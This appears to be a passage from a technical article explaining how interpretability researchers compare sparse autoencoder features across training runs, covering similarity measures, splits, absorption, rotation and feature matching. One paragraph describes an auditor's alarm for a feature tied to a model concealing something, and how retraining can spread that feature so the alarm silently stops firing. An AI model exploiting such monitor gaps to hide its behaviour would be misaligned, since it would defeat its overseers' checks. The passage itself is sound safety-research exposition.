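# How to Tell Whether Two Interpretability Runs Found the Same Features

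## Learned feature sets and why runs are compared

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One widely used group of methods learns a set of *features*, which are directions in the space of those numbers. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. A *run* is one training of such a method, with its own random seed, size and data. A second run on the same network usually produces a different set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) showed this with runs that differed only in their seed.

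Two runs' feature sets may differ because one contains something the other lacks. They may also differ because the runs divided the same material in different ways or, in the simplest case, only because the features are listed in a different order. Looking at the sets side by side is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the methods for determining this measure different things.

### From neurons to learned features

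Each layer of a language model computes an *activation vector* for each token (a word or part of one). This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers all read from and add to a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of *neurons* that each apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of their inputs.

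Researchers first tried to read networks one neuron at a time. Some neurons do respond to a single recognisable thing, but many are *polysemantic*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as responding strongly to two distinct concepts and influencing the behaviour tied to both. The best-known explanation came from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks and synthetic data. When the data had many features but each occurred only rarely, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. If large networks do the same, the natural unit of analysis is a direction that runs across many neurons, and researchers have to find those directions. There is even less reason to study individual axes in the residual stream because, as Barez and colleagues point out, no operation there singles them out, so a concept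 may lie along any direction.

Some researchers, including several at the interpretability company Goodfire, now dispute this account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread the standard examples of superposition. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%. If neurons turn out to be good enough units, part of the problem of comparing runs goes away, because researchers can use the network's existing neurons instead of learning a separate set of features. The problem would remain for the residual stream and for comparisons between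 separately trained networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. An encoder computes a list of nonnegative numbers $z$ from the activation vector $x$, one number per feature, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

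Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the *encoder row* of one feature and sets how strongly that feature responds to an input. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. What remains in entry $z_i$ is the *code* of feature $i$, and a feature with a code above zero is active. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a *decoder direction* $d_i$, a vector of length one, so the decoder computes a weighted sum:

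$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

The term $z_i d_i$ is the *contribution* of feature $i$ on this input. A feature consists of its decoder direction and its code on every input, and all the features of one run make up that run's *dictionary*. A dictionary's size $n$ is normally several times the number of entries in $x$, but it can be far larger. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

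Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent so that the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ becomes small over a very large number of activation vectors. That goal alone would not make the codes sparse. The older remedy takes ReLU as $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and adds an *L1 penalty*, the sum of the codes times a constant $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

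Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active features. But that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, as Barez and colleagues explain, so it gives gradient descent no signal, and the loss penalises the sum of the codes instead. The other common remedy, *TopK*, uses a $\sigma$ that keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets all others to zero. Its loss is the squared error alone, with no penalty.

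A toy case with two-dimensional activations and three features shows the difference. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder rows equal them, and all the biases $b$ are zero. For the activation vector (3.2, 4.1), the encoder computes 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. TopK with $k$ = 1 keeps only the 5.2, so the reconstruction is 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), with a squared error of 0.01.

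With the same directions and an L1 penalty with $\lambda$ = 0.4, features 1 and 2 together could rebuild the vector exactly, with codes of 3.2 and 4.1, but the penalty would be 0.4 × 7.3 = 2.92. Feature 3 alone, with its code of 5.2, gives a total loss of 0.01 + 2.08 = 2.09, which is why the penalty favours few active features. The penalty also shrinks the codes. Lowering feature 3's code to 5.0 worsens the reconstruction to (3.0, 4.0), with a squared error of 0.05, but reduces the total loss to 2.05. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK. Several later designs also try to avoid it. JumpReLU SAEs, for example, learn a separate threshold for each feature and leave any code above its threshold at full strength.

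The fixed length of the decoder directions matters for two reasons. Without it, an SAE trained with an L1 penalty could reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser, by halving every code and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Two runs could also differ spuriously by holding the same feature at different scales, since Paulo and Belrose note that scaling a ReLU unit's input up and its output down by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged.

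### Measuring likeness, and the problem of order

The simplest way to compare two features is by the angle between their decoder directions. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Decoder directions have length one, so their cosine similarity is just their dot product. In the toy dictionary, it is 0.6 between features 1 and 3 and 0 between features 1 and 2.

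Many papers count two features as the same when their cosine reaches a *match threshold* of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose use this value, as do Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Two random directions will hardly ever reach it, since in 768 dimensions their cosine is seldom above 0.1. The threshold is still fairly loose, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and each direction then accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Papers also differ on the sign. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) takes the absolute value of the cosine, so it counts a direction and its exact opposite as a match, although with nonnegative codes the two push a reconstruction in opposite directions.

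The other basic measure is the *correlation* of two features' codes. Run both dictionaries on the same inputs $t$, write $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the two codes, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ for their averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}$$

A feature with codes of 0, 0, 2, 4 on four inputs correlates perfectly with one whose codes are 0, 0, 1, 2, because the codes differ only in scale. Its correlation with a feature whose codes are 3, 0, 0, 0 is −0.52. Cosine similarity between decoder directions needs no data and compares what two features add to a reconstruction, whereas correlation compares the inputs on which they are active. The two measures can disagree because an SAE learns its encoder rows separately from its decoder directions.

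Both measures apply to a pair of features, but nothing in an SAE determines which features to pair. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a "shuffled" SAE. Reordering the rows of the encoder matrix and the columns of the decoder matrix in the same way leaves the SAE's function and features unchanged, though its weights may look very different. If a second run learned the toy dictionary exactly but lists it as (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0), (0, 1), comparing the two dictionaries position by position gives cosines of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, an average of 0.47. After reordering, all three cosines are 1. Three features have only six possible orders, so one could try them all. Paulo and Belrose worked with dictionaries of 32,768 features, which have far too many orders to try, so pairing the features is itself a computational problem.

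Features that are never active, called *dead* features, also complicate the comparison. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary could be dead without countermeasures; with them, the share in their largest SAE was 7%. A dead feature with no match in the other run is hardly evidence that the runs disagree about the network, so the reported overlap depends partly on whether a study excludes dead features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* excludes them with a rough filter, keeping only features whose encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine above 0.1.

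### One network, two sizes, two networks

"Comparing dictionaries" can mean several things, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Two dictionaries are easiest to compare when they have the same size and come from the same layer of the same network. Both decoders write into the same space, so the cosine similarity between two features directly measures how closely their directions match. If only the seed differs, any remaining disagreement comes from the seed. Researchers have to check that the seeds do differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. A concurrent study used SAEs from that collection to align features between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that its good results depended on the shared seed.

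When the dictionaries differ in size, cosines are still meaningful, but the features cannot all be paired one to one. If one dictionary has 16,384 features and the other has 32,768, at least half of the larger one will be unpaired, however well the two agree. Larger dictionaries also tend to have more specific features. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a smaller dictionary may have one feature for "bank" in every sense, while a larger one has separate features for investment banks and river banks.

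Dictionaries from two separately trained networks are harder to compare because the activation spaces need not share axes. Suppose we rotate the toy network's activation space by 90 degrees and adjust all the weights that read from it and write to it so that the outputs stay the same. The decoder directions become (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each feature now has a cosine of 0 with its counterpart, but its codes are unchanged, and so is their correlation. Training does not favor any particular orientation of a residual stream. MLP neurons are more constrained because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which fixes the axes, but two networks can still have the neurons in a different order. To compare features across networks, we therefore have to use codes over shared inputs or first learn a map between the spaces.

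*PhysSAE* (2026) shows why the two kinds of seed need separate names. It trains networks to solve differential equations, using several seeds for each, and then trains three SAEs from different seeds on every resulting network. Between SAEs on the same network, paired features had a mean cosine of only about 0.35, but a summary measure of how localised the features' causal effects are was stable across network seeds. Someone who reported only that "results were stable across seeds" could be referring to either kind of seed, and here the two comparisons gave opposite results.

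### What depends on the answer

Researchers compare runs partly to learn whether a feature belongs to the network or to the run. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that SAEs might "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which would let researchers check properties such as that a model will never lie. They observe that this hope seems to assume a single correct list exists. If another seed yields another list, a feature's absence from one list is little evidence about the network. Even a feature that appears with a convincing description is weaker evidence than it looks. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still gave plausible descriptions. They also ask what it means when a feature fails to reappear, since the new dictionary may lack that direction or may cover the same region with other directions. Variation between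 runs also matters when comparing SAE designs. Barez and colleagues warn that when two designs differ less than two seeds of one design do, the difference may have nothing to do with the design.

Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs on which it is most active, and to reuse the name they must find the feature again in the next run. Even a good match may not be enough to justify reusing it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched features in a vision model have the same effect on the output, but leaves open whether features with the same effect also keep their names. Answering that would take denser annotations of object parts and textures.

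By late 2026, some of the field's effort had moved away from complete inventories of features. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully decompose networks into interpretable components, but now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some newer tools don't use a dictionary. For example, the natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translate an activation vector directly into a text description.

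When a safety claim rests on a learned feature, it must still hold after retraining. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that is active when a model conceals something, and builds an alarm that goes off when the feature's code is high. The developer then updates the model, and the auditor trains a new SAE on the new activations and attaches the alarm to the most similar feature. If the alarm never goes off after that, the model may have stopped concealing things, or the new SAE may have spread the old direction over several features, none of which has a code high enough to trigger the alarm.

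## What it means for features to be the same, split, merged or rotated

After retraining, the feature that triggers the auditor's alarm may be the same as the old one, a fragment of it, or a mixture of it with something else. Whether the alarm still works depends on which of these it is. Telling them apart requires exact definitions, and those definitions depend on which part of a feature we compare.

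### Four levels of agreement

Two features can agree in decoder direction, code, contribution (the code multiplied by the decoder direction) and effect. A feature's *effect* is the change in the network's output when a researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation vector and runs the later layers on the result. This operation is called *ablation*.

For codes, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use a cosine similarity over inputs. It is the correlation formula without the subtraction of averages:

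$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

Since codes are never negative, this *code cosine* lies between 0 and 1. For features active on only a small share of inputs, it is close to the correlation.

Two features can match at one level and differ at another, as a small example shows. Suppose a feature has direction (1, 0) and codes 2, 2, 0, 0 on four inputs, and the later layers leave the first coordinate unchanged and multiply the second by 5. The table compares this feature with three others. Each error in the last two columns is the squared difference between the two features' contributions or effects, summed over the inputs and divided by the summed squared size of the original feature's contributions or effects. An error of 0 means perfect agreement, and a feature that is never active would have an error of 1.

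| Other feature | Direction cosine | Code cosine | Contribution error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), codes 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1), codes 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| (0.96, 0.28), codes 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.96 |

Features can match perfectly in direction while their codes disagree completely, and the reverse is also possible. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that both can happen even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation vector exactly. The feature at (0.96, 0.28) makes nearly the same contribution as the original, but its effect is quite different because the later layers amplify the coordinate along which the two differ slightly.

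Direction and code combine into contribution by a simple rule, which *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses to predict effects. Let $c_d$ be the direction cosine, $c_z$ the code cosine, and $s$ the overall size of the second feature's codes relative to the first's. Expanding the squared difference gives

$$\text{contribution error} = 1 + s^2 - 2\,s\,c_d\,c_z$$

The two cosines multiply, so moderate disagreement at both levels produces a larger error than either cosine alone suggests. With both cosines at 0.7 and codes of equal size, the error is 1.02, slightly worse than the error of 1 from replacing the first feature with nothing. The paper's tolerance is an error of 0.25, which for codes of equal size requires a product of 0.875, or two cosines of about 0.94.

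Both gaps appear in trained SAEs. In the same paper, Li copied SAEs trained on vision models and permuted the encoder rows among the features without changing the decoder directions. All 640 sampled pairs had a direction cosine of 1, but none had matching effects. Separately, two features from different seeds had a contribution error of only 0.178 but an effect error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on images not used to select the pair.

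Only exact agreement between contributions reliably carries over to effects. If two contributions are equal on every input, their effects are equal too, but equal effects don't imply equal contributions. For example, if the later layers just added the two coordinates together, the features at (1, 0) and (0, 1) with codes 2, 2, 0, 0 would have identical effects despite being perpendicular. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when the later layers act linearly, the similarity of two effects equals the code cosine times the cosine between the directions after those layers have transformed them. The similarity therefore can't exceed the code cosine, so features that are active on different inputs can't have the same effect on the output.

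### Identity, splits and merges

Two features are *identical* when they have the same direction and the same code on every input. Features from separately trained runs will not match exactly, so researchers call two features the same when they are close enough at one or two of the four levels. The results depend on which levels they pick.

A feature $p$ in one run *splits* into features 1 to $k$ in the other when those $k$ features, its children, divide its inputs among themselves and together do its work:

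$$z_p(x)\,d_p \approx z_1(x)\,d_1 + \dots + z_k(x)\,d_k, \quad \text{with at most one child active on each input } x$$

A *merge* is the same relation seen from the other run, where $k$ features correspond to one feature in the first. Neither term implies that a feature actually split or merged during training. In real dictionaries the division is rarely this clean, and the children may overlap or miss some of the parent's inputs.

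The best-known example comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model in 2023. A smaller dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger one had three: one active on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ASCII text (recounted in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a plainer case in an SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B, which had one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues did not consider this a problem in itself, since both features are easy to find and some tasks may call for the finer distinction.

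How similar is a parent to its children? Suppose that a parent with code $z$ splits into $k$ children, each of which has the same code $z$ on its own share of the inputs and zero elsewhere. Let $m$ be the sum of $z^2$ over all the parent's inputs and $m_i$ the sum over child $i$'s share. The product of the two codes is $z^2$ on the child's inputs and zero on all others, so the code cosine is

$$\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

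Suvorikova and colleagues derive the same expression. In an even split, each $m_i$ is $m/k$ and the code cosine is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.707 for two children and 0.577 for three. With a match threshold of 0.7, the children of an even two-way split therefore pass and those of an even three-way split fail. At that threshold, a child passes only if it has at least 49% of the parent's total squared code. In an 80/20 split, the children have cosines of 0.89 and 0.45, so a researcher who looked only at the passing pair would see a good match and no sign of a split.

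Directions follow a different formula. Suppose that every two children have the same cosine $\rho$ and that the parent points along their mean. The sum of the $k$ directions has squared length $k + k(k-1)\rho$, and its dot product with any one child is $1 + (k-1)\rho$. Dividing the dot product by the length of the sum gives the parent's cosine with each child:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

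With perpendicular children ($\rho = 0$), this again equals $1/\sqrt{k}$. Real children are often closer together than that. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a feature for punctuation that splits into separate ones for commas, periods and question marks. The general direction for punctuation survives as a part of each child's direction, because a comma is also a punctuation mark. This shared part raises $\rho$, and the parent's direction then stays close to every child:

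| Children $k$ | Code cosine (also direction cosine at $\rho = 0$) | Direction cosine at $\rho = 0.3$ | Direction cosine at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.730 | 0.816 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.663 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.608 | 0.742 |

As $k$ grows, the direction cosine falls towards $\sqrt{\rho}$, so for any $\rho$ above 0.49 it never drops below 0.7. For a ten-way split with $\rho = 0.5$, comparing directions would count all ten children as the same feature as the parent, while comparing codes would count none of them. Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because a split changes codes more than directions, which makes a threshold of 0.7 a much stricter test for codes.

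### Absorption and composition

A split replaces the general feature, whereas in *absorption* the general feature remains but is inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. If a specific feature applies to only some of a general feature's inputs, both are active on those inputs in a run without absorption. In a run with absorption, only the specific feature is active on them, and its direction combines the general feature's direction with its own.

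Chanin and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2024 after studying a feature in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens beginning with that letter, but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word and its spelling variants was active instead. To see whether this second feature also carried first-letter information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S" in the model's activations. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers removed the probe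 direction from the feature.

The sparsity objective explains why this happens. Suppose the general and specific directions are perpendicular and both apply to an input with strength 1. Two separate features need two codes of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with a code of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second is sparser. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data with four known features. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE learned a general feature that did not fire when the specific one was present. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four.

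Absorption can make two runs look more alike than they are. In that synthetic setting, the general feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so absorption removes a fifth of the general feature's inputs. Between a run with absorption and one without, the general feature has a direction cosine of 1 and a code cosine of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89. The specific feature has identical codes up to scale, and if its new direction is an equal mix of the two, its direction cosine is 0.707. Both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7 for both directions and codes, yet an alarm moved from the general feature without absorption to the one with it would miss one case in five. Bussmann and colleagues found a similar pair in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-feature dictionary had a feature for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". The corresponding feature in a 1,000-feature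 dictionary did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature.

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of detected absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, puts the highest average rates at about 0.35 and reports more absorption in larger and sparser dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues consider their measure an underestimate, because it counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. Newer designs reduce absorption. The Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest, so later features can't fill gaps in a general feature during that reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) found that both Matryoshka SAEs and its own design did better than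 TopK SAEs on measures of splitting and absorption.

A specific feature may not nest neatly inside a general one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) revisited the first-letter task and compared the sets of tokens on which features are active. For 99.99% of absorbing features, neither their set nor the general feature's contained the other, and about half of their tokens did not start with the letter. One feature that took over tokens from the "s" feature covered the fragment "st", including in "estanding". On this account, absorption is often an overlap between two SAE features whose boundaries need not match human categories. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as degrees of one thing, the share of a feature's direction that leaks into another feature. That may be a sensible training target, but the distinction still matters for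 comparing runs, because a split leaves no general feature to find, while absorption leaves one with exceptions missing from its label.

*Composition* also produces a feature whose direction is a sum of others, but for a different reason. A composed feature stands for several features of the other run that are active *together*:

$$z_c(x)\,d_c \approx z_1(x)\,d_1 + \dots + z_k(x)\,d_k, \quad \text{with all } k \text{ parts active whenever } c \text{ is}$$

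The equation is the same as for a split, but the single feature is now the more specific one and the condition on the codes is reversed. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and represent it with one. The direction of "blue square" would then be the normalised sum of "blue" and "square". If those two are perpendicular, its cosine with each would be 0.707. They also found a feature for "Einstein" that decomposes into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

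Coloured shapes also show that two relations can hold at once. "Blue" in the six-feature dictionary splits into blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, and "square" splits into one feature for each colour. Each of the nine features is therefore a child of one colour and one shape, so a family tree that gives every feature a single parent cannot describe this pair of dictionaries. If all combinations are equally common and equally strong, the code cosine of "blue" with "blue square" is 0.577, although the cosine between their directions passes the 0.7 threshold.

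### Rotation, and why nonnegative codes mostly prevent it

Two groups of features are *rotations* of each other if they span the same subspace but their features point in different directions within it. Neither group is finer or coarser than the other, and both may reconstruct the activations equally well.

Some methods allow features to be rotated freely. In two dimensions, any pair of perpendicular directions can express any vector if codes can be negative. SAE codes can't be negative, so the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild only the vectors in the quarter of the plane between them. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which cover a different quarter. The rotated pair would need codes of 0.71 and −0.71 to rebuild (1, 0), which lies outside that quarter.

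The restriction holds in any number of dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the vectors that can be built from a group of features with nonnegative codes form a *cone*. Suppose two groups of $k$ linearly independent features have the same cone, and let the columns of the matrices $D_A$ and $D_B$ be their directions. Each direction in either group must then be a nonnegative combination of those in the other, so $D_A = D_B M$ and $D_B = D_A N$, where $M$ and $N$ have no negative entries and $MN$ is the identity matrix. This is possible only if $M$ has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. Because all the directions have length one, that entry is 1, and the two groups contain the same features, possibly in a different order.

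This argument can fail in two ways. First, the data may fill only part of a cone, so several groups of features could enclose them, although the L1 penalty then favours the narrowest fit. Second, and more importantly, a group may have more features than the subspace has dimensions, and these features may point in enough directions to cover the whole subspace. For example, four features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can rebuild every vector in a plane with nonnegative codes, and so can four at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°.

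Whether training favours one of these groups depends on the data. If all the activations lie along 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the features at those angles need one code of 1 for an activation of length 1. The other group needs two codes of 0.71, a total of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the first group. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle, the average total is about 1.27 for both groups, so the loss is the same and the features' angles depend on the random seed.

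Circles of this kind do seem to exist in language models. Bhalla and colleagues found that days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours form curved structures in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the curve, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points on a circle and found that the features *tile* it, with each feature active on its own arc. A larger dictionary covers the circle with more and shorter arcs. On a perfect circle, the first arc can begin anywhere. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of the instability between runs comes from different but equally valid tilings. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar possibility, that seeds might settle on different ways of "linearizing"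 nonlinear features.

This explanation may not hold for real SAEs. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, additional features soon stopped helping and the SAEs no longer tiled the shape. They leave open how real SAEs behave. Real cycles can also have preferred points, such as the seven days of the week, which could keep the features from rotating. Still, Gerasimov and colleagues report that features which don't recur individually often lie in subspaces that do, as one would expect if rotation is common.

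### Absence, and the seven-feature example

A feature is *absent* from the other run when no feature or group of features there accounts for its contribution. The definition must include groups because a split feature can otherwise look absent. If a parent splits evenly into three perpendicular children, its best cosine is only 0.577, even though the children together account for it. Leask and colleagues use the best cosine as a practical test for what they call novel features, with a cut-off of 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. They chose both values by looking at the data, so neither is a general boundary between absent and split features.

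Two small invented dictionaries put four of these relations side by side. Both have seven features, and their directions lie in a space with six perpendicular axes, $e_1$ to $e_6$:

| Relation | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | $a_1 = e_1$ | $b_1 = e_1$ |
| Split from A to B, merge from B to A | $a_2 = (e_2 + e_3)/\sqrt{2}$ | $b_2 = e_2$, $b_3 = e_3$ |
| Rotation | $a_3$ to $a_6$ at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° in the plane of $e_4$ and $e_5$ | $b_4$ to $b_7$ at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° in the same plane |
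| Absence | $a_7 = e_6$ | none |

The example also needs codes. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ have equal codes on every input. Let $b_2$ and $b_3$ be active on separate, equally large sets of inputs, with the same constant strength, and let $a_2$ be active on all of those inputs, also with constant strength. Then $a_2$ has a cosine of 0.707 with each of $b_2$ and $b_3$, in both direction and code. If $b_2$ and $b_3$ were instead always active together and equally strong, the same three directions would illustrate composition, with $a_2$ as the composed feature, so comparing directions alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

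In the plane of $e_4$ and $e_5$, the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Both runs reconstruct each point exactly, with at most two neighbouring features active. For the point at 30°, run A uses $a_3$ and $a_4$ with codes of 0.87 and 0.50, and run B uses $b_4$ and $b_7$ with codes of 0.97 and 0.26. Each of $a_3$ to $a_6$ has a cosine of 0.707 with two of run B's four features in the plane and −0.707 with the other two. No feature in one group corresponds to a single feature in the other, but the two groups span the same plane.

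The remaining feature, $a_7$, is perpendicular to every feature in run B, which uses its seventh feature for the split instead. Because the dictionaries are the same size, a pairing that uses every feature exactly once must still match $a_7$ with a feature in run B.

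## One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching

Most comparisons between runs pair up the features and then measure how similar the two features in each pair are. In a *one-to-one matching*, every feature gets exactly one partner and no two features share one. In a *nearest-neighbour matching*, each feature's partner is the most similar feature in the other run, so several features may share a partner. The idea is older than SAEs. Li and colleagues matched the neurons of separately trained image networks in 2015. For SAEs, researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine between decoder directions.

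### The assignment problem

Mathematicians call the search for the best one-to-one matching the *assignment problem*. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between feature $i$ of run A and feature $j$ of run B, and let a matching $\pi$ pair feature $i$ with feature $\pi(i)$. The best matching has the largest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{i,\pi(i)}$$

An obvious shortcut is to pair the two most similar features first, then the two most similar of those that remain, and so on. It can fail with only two features per run. Suppose features $p$ and $q$ of run A have these cosines with features $r$ and $t$ of run B:

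| | $r$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| $q$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing $p$ with $r$ first leaves $q$ with $t$, for a total of 1.0. Pairing $p$ with $t$ and $q$ with $r$ gives 1.6.

The *Hungarian algorithm*, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best matching without trying every order. It gives each feature of run A a number $u_i$ and each feature of run B a number $v_j$, so that $u_i + v_j$ is always at least $s_{ij}$. A one-to-one matching uses each feature once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all these numbers. The algorithm pairs features only where $u_i + v_j$ equals $s_{ij}$. When it runs out of such pairs, it rearranges existing pairs to free a partner or, if no rearrangement works, adjusts the numbers so that new pairs qualify. Once every feature has a partner, the total equals the upper bound, so no other matching can have a higher total. In the small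 example, the numbers 0.8 for $p$, 0.7 for $q$, 0.1 for $r$ and 0 for $t$ satisfy the condition and sum to 1.6, which proves that 1.6 is the maximum.

The computation for one-to-one matching grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so doubling the size multiplies it by about eight. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 features.

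For the seven-feature example, the algorithm could return this matching:

| Run A | Run B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_1$ | 1 |
| $a_2$ | $b_2$ | 0.707 |
| $a_3$, $a_4$, $a_5$, $a_6$ | $b_4$, $b_5$, $b_6$, $b_7$ | 0.707 each |
| $a_7$ | $b_3$ | 0 |

The mean cosine is (1 + 5 × 0.707 + 0)/7 = 0.648. No other matching gives a higher mean, because every feature of run A already has the highest cosine available to it. Six of the seven pairs have a cosine above 0.70, but only one is above 0.71. The result doesn't show that $b_3$ does half of what $a_2$ does. The algorithm pairs $b_3$ with the unrelated $a_7$ because they are the only two features left.

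Four different matchings have a mean of 0.648, because we could also swap $b_2$ and $b_3$, or pair each of the four features in the plane with its neighbour on the other side. Which one the algorithm returns depends on the implementation. Exact ties rarely occur in trained dictionaries, but near ties have a similar effect, since a tiny change in the weights can give a feature a different partner.

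### Nearest neighbours and the mean maximum cosine

Nearest-neighbour matching skips the assignment step. Each feature takes the counterpart with the highest cosine, and the average of these cosines is the *mean maximum cosine*:

$$\text{MMC}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

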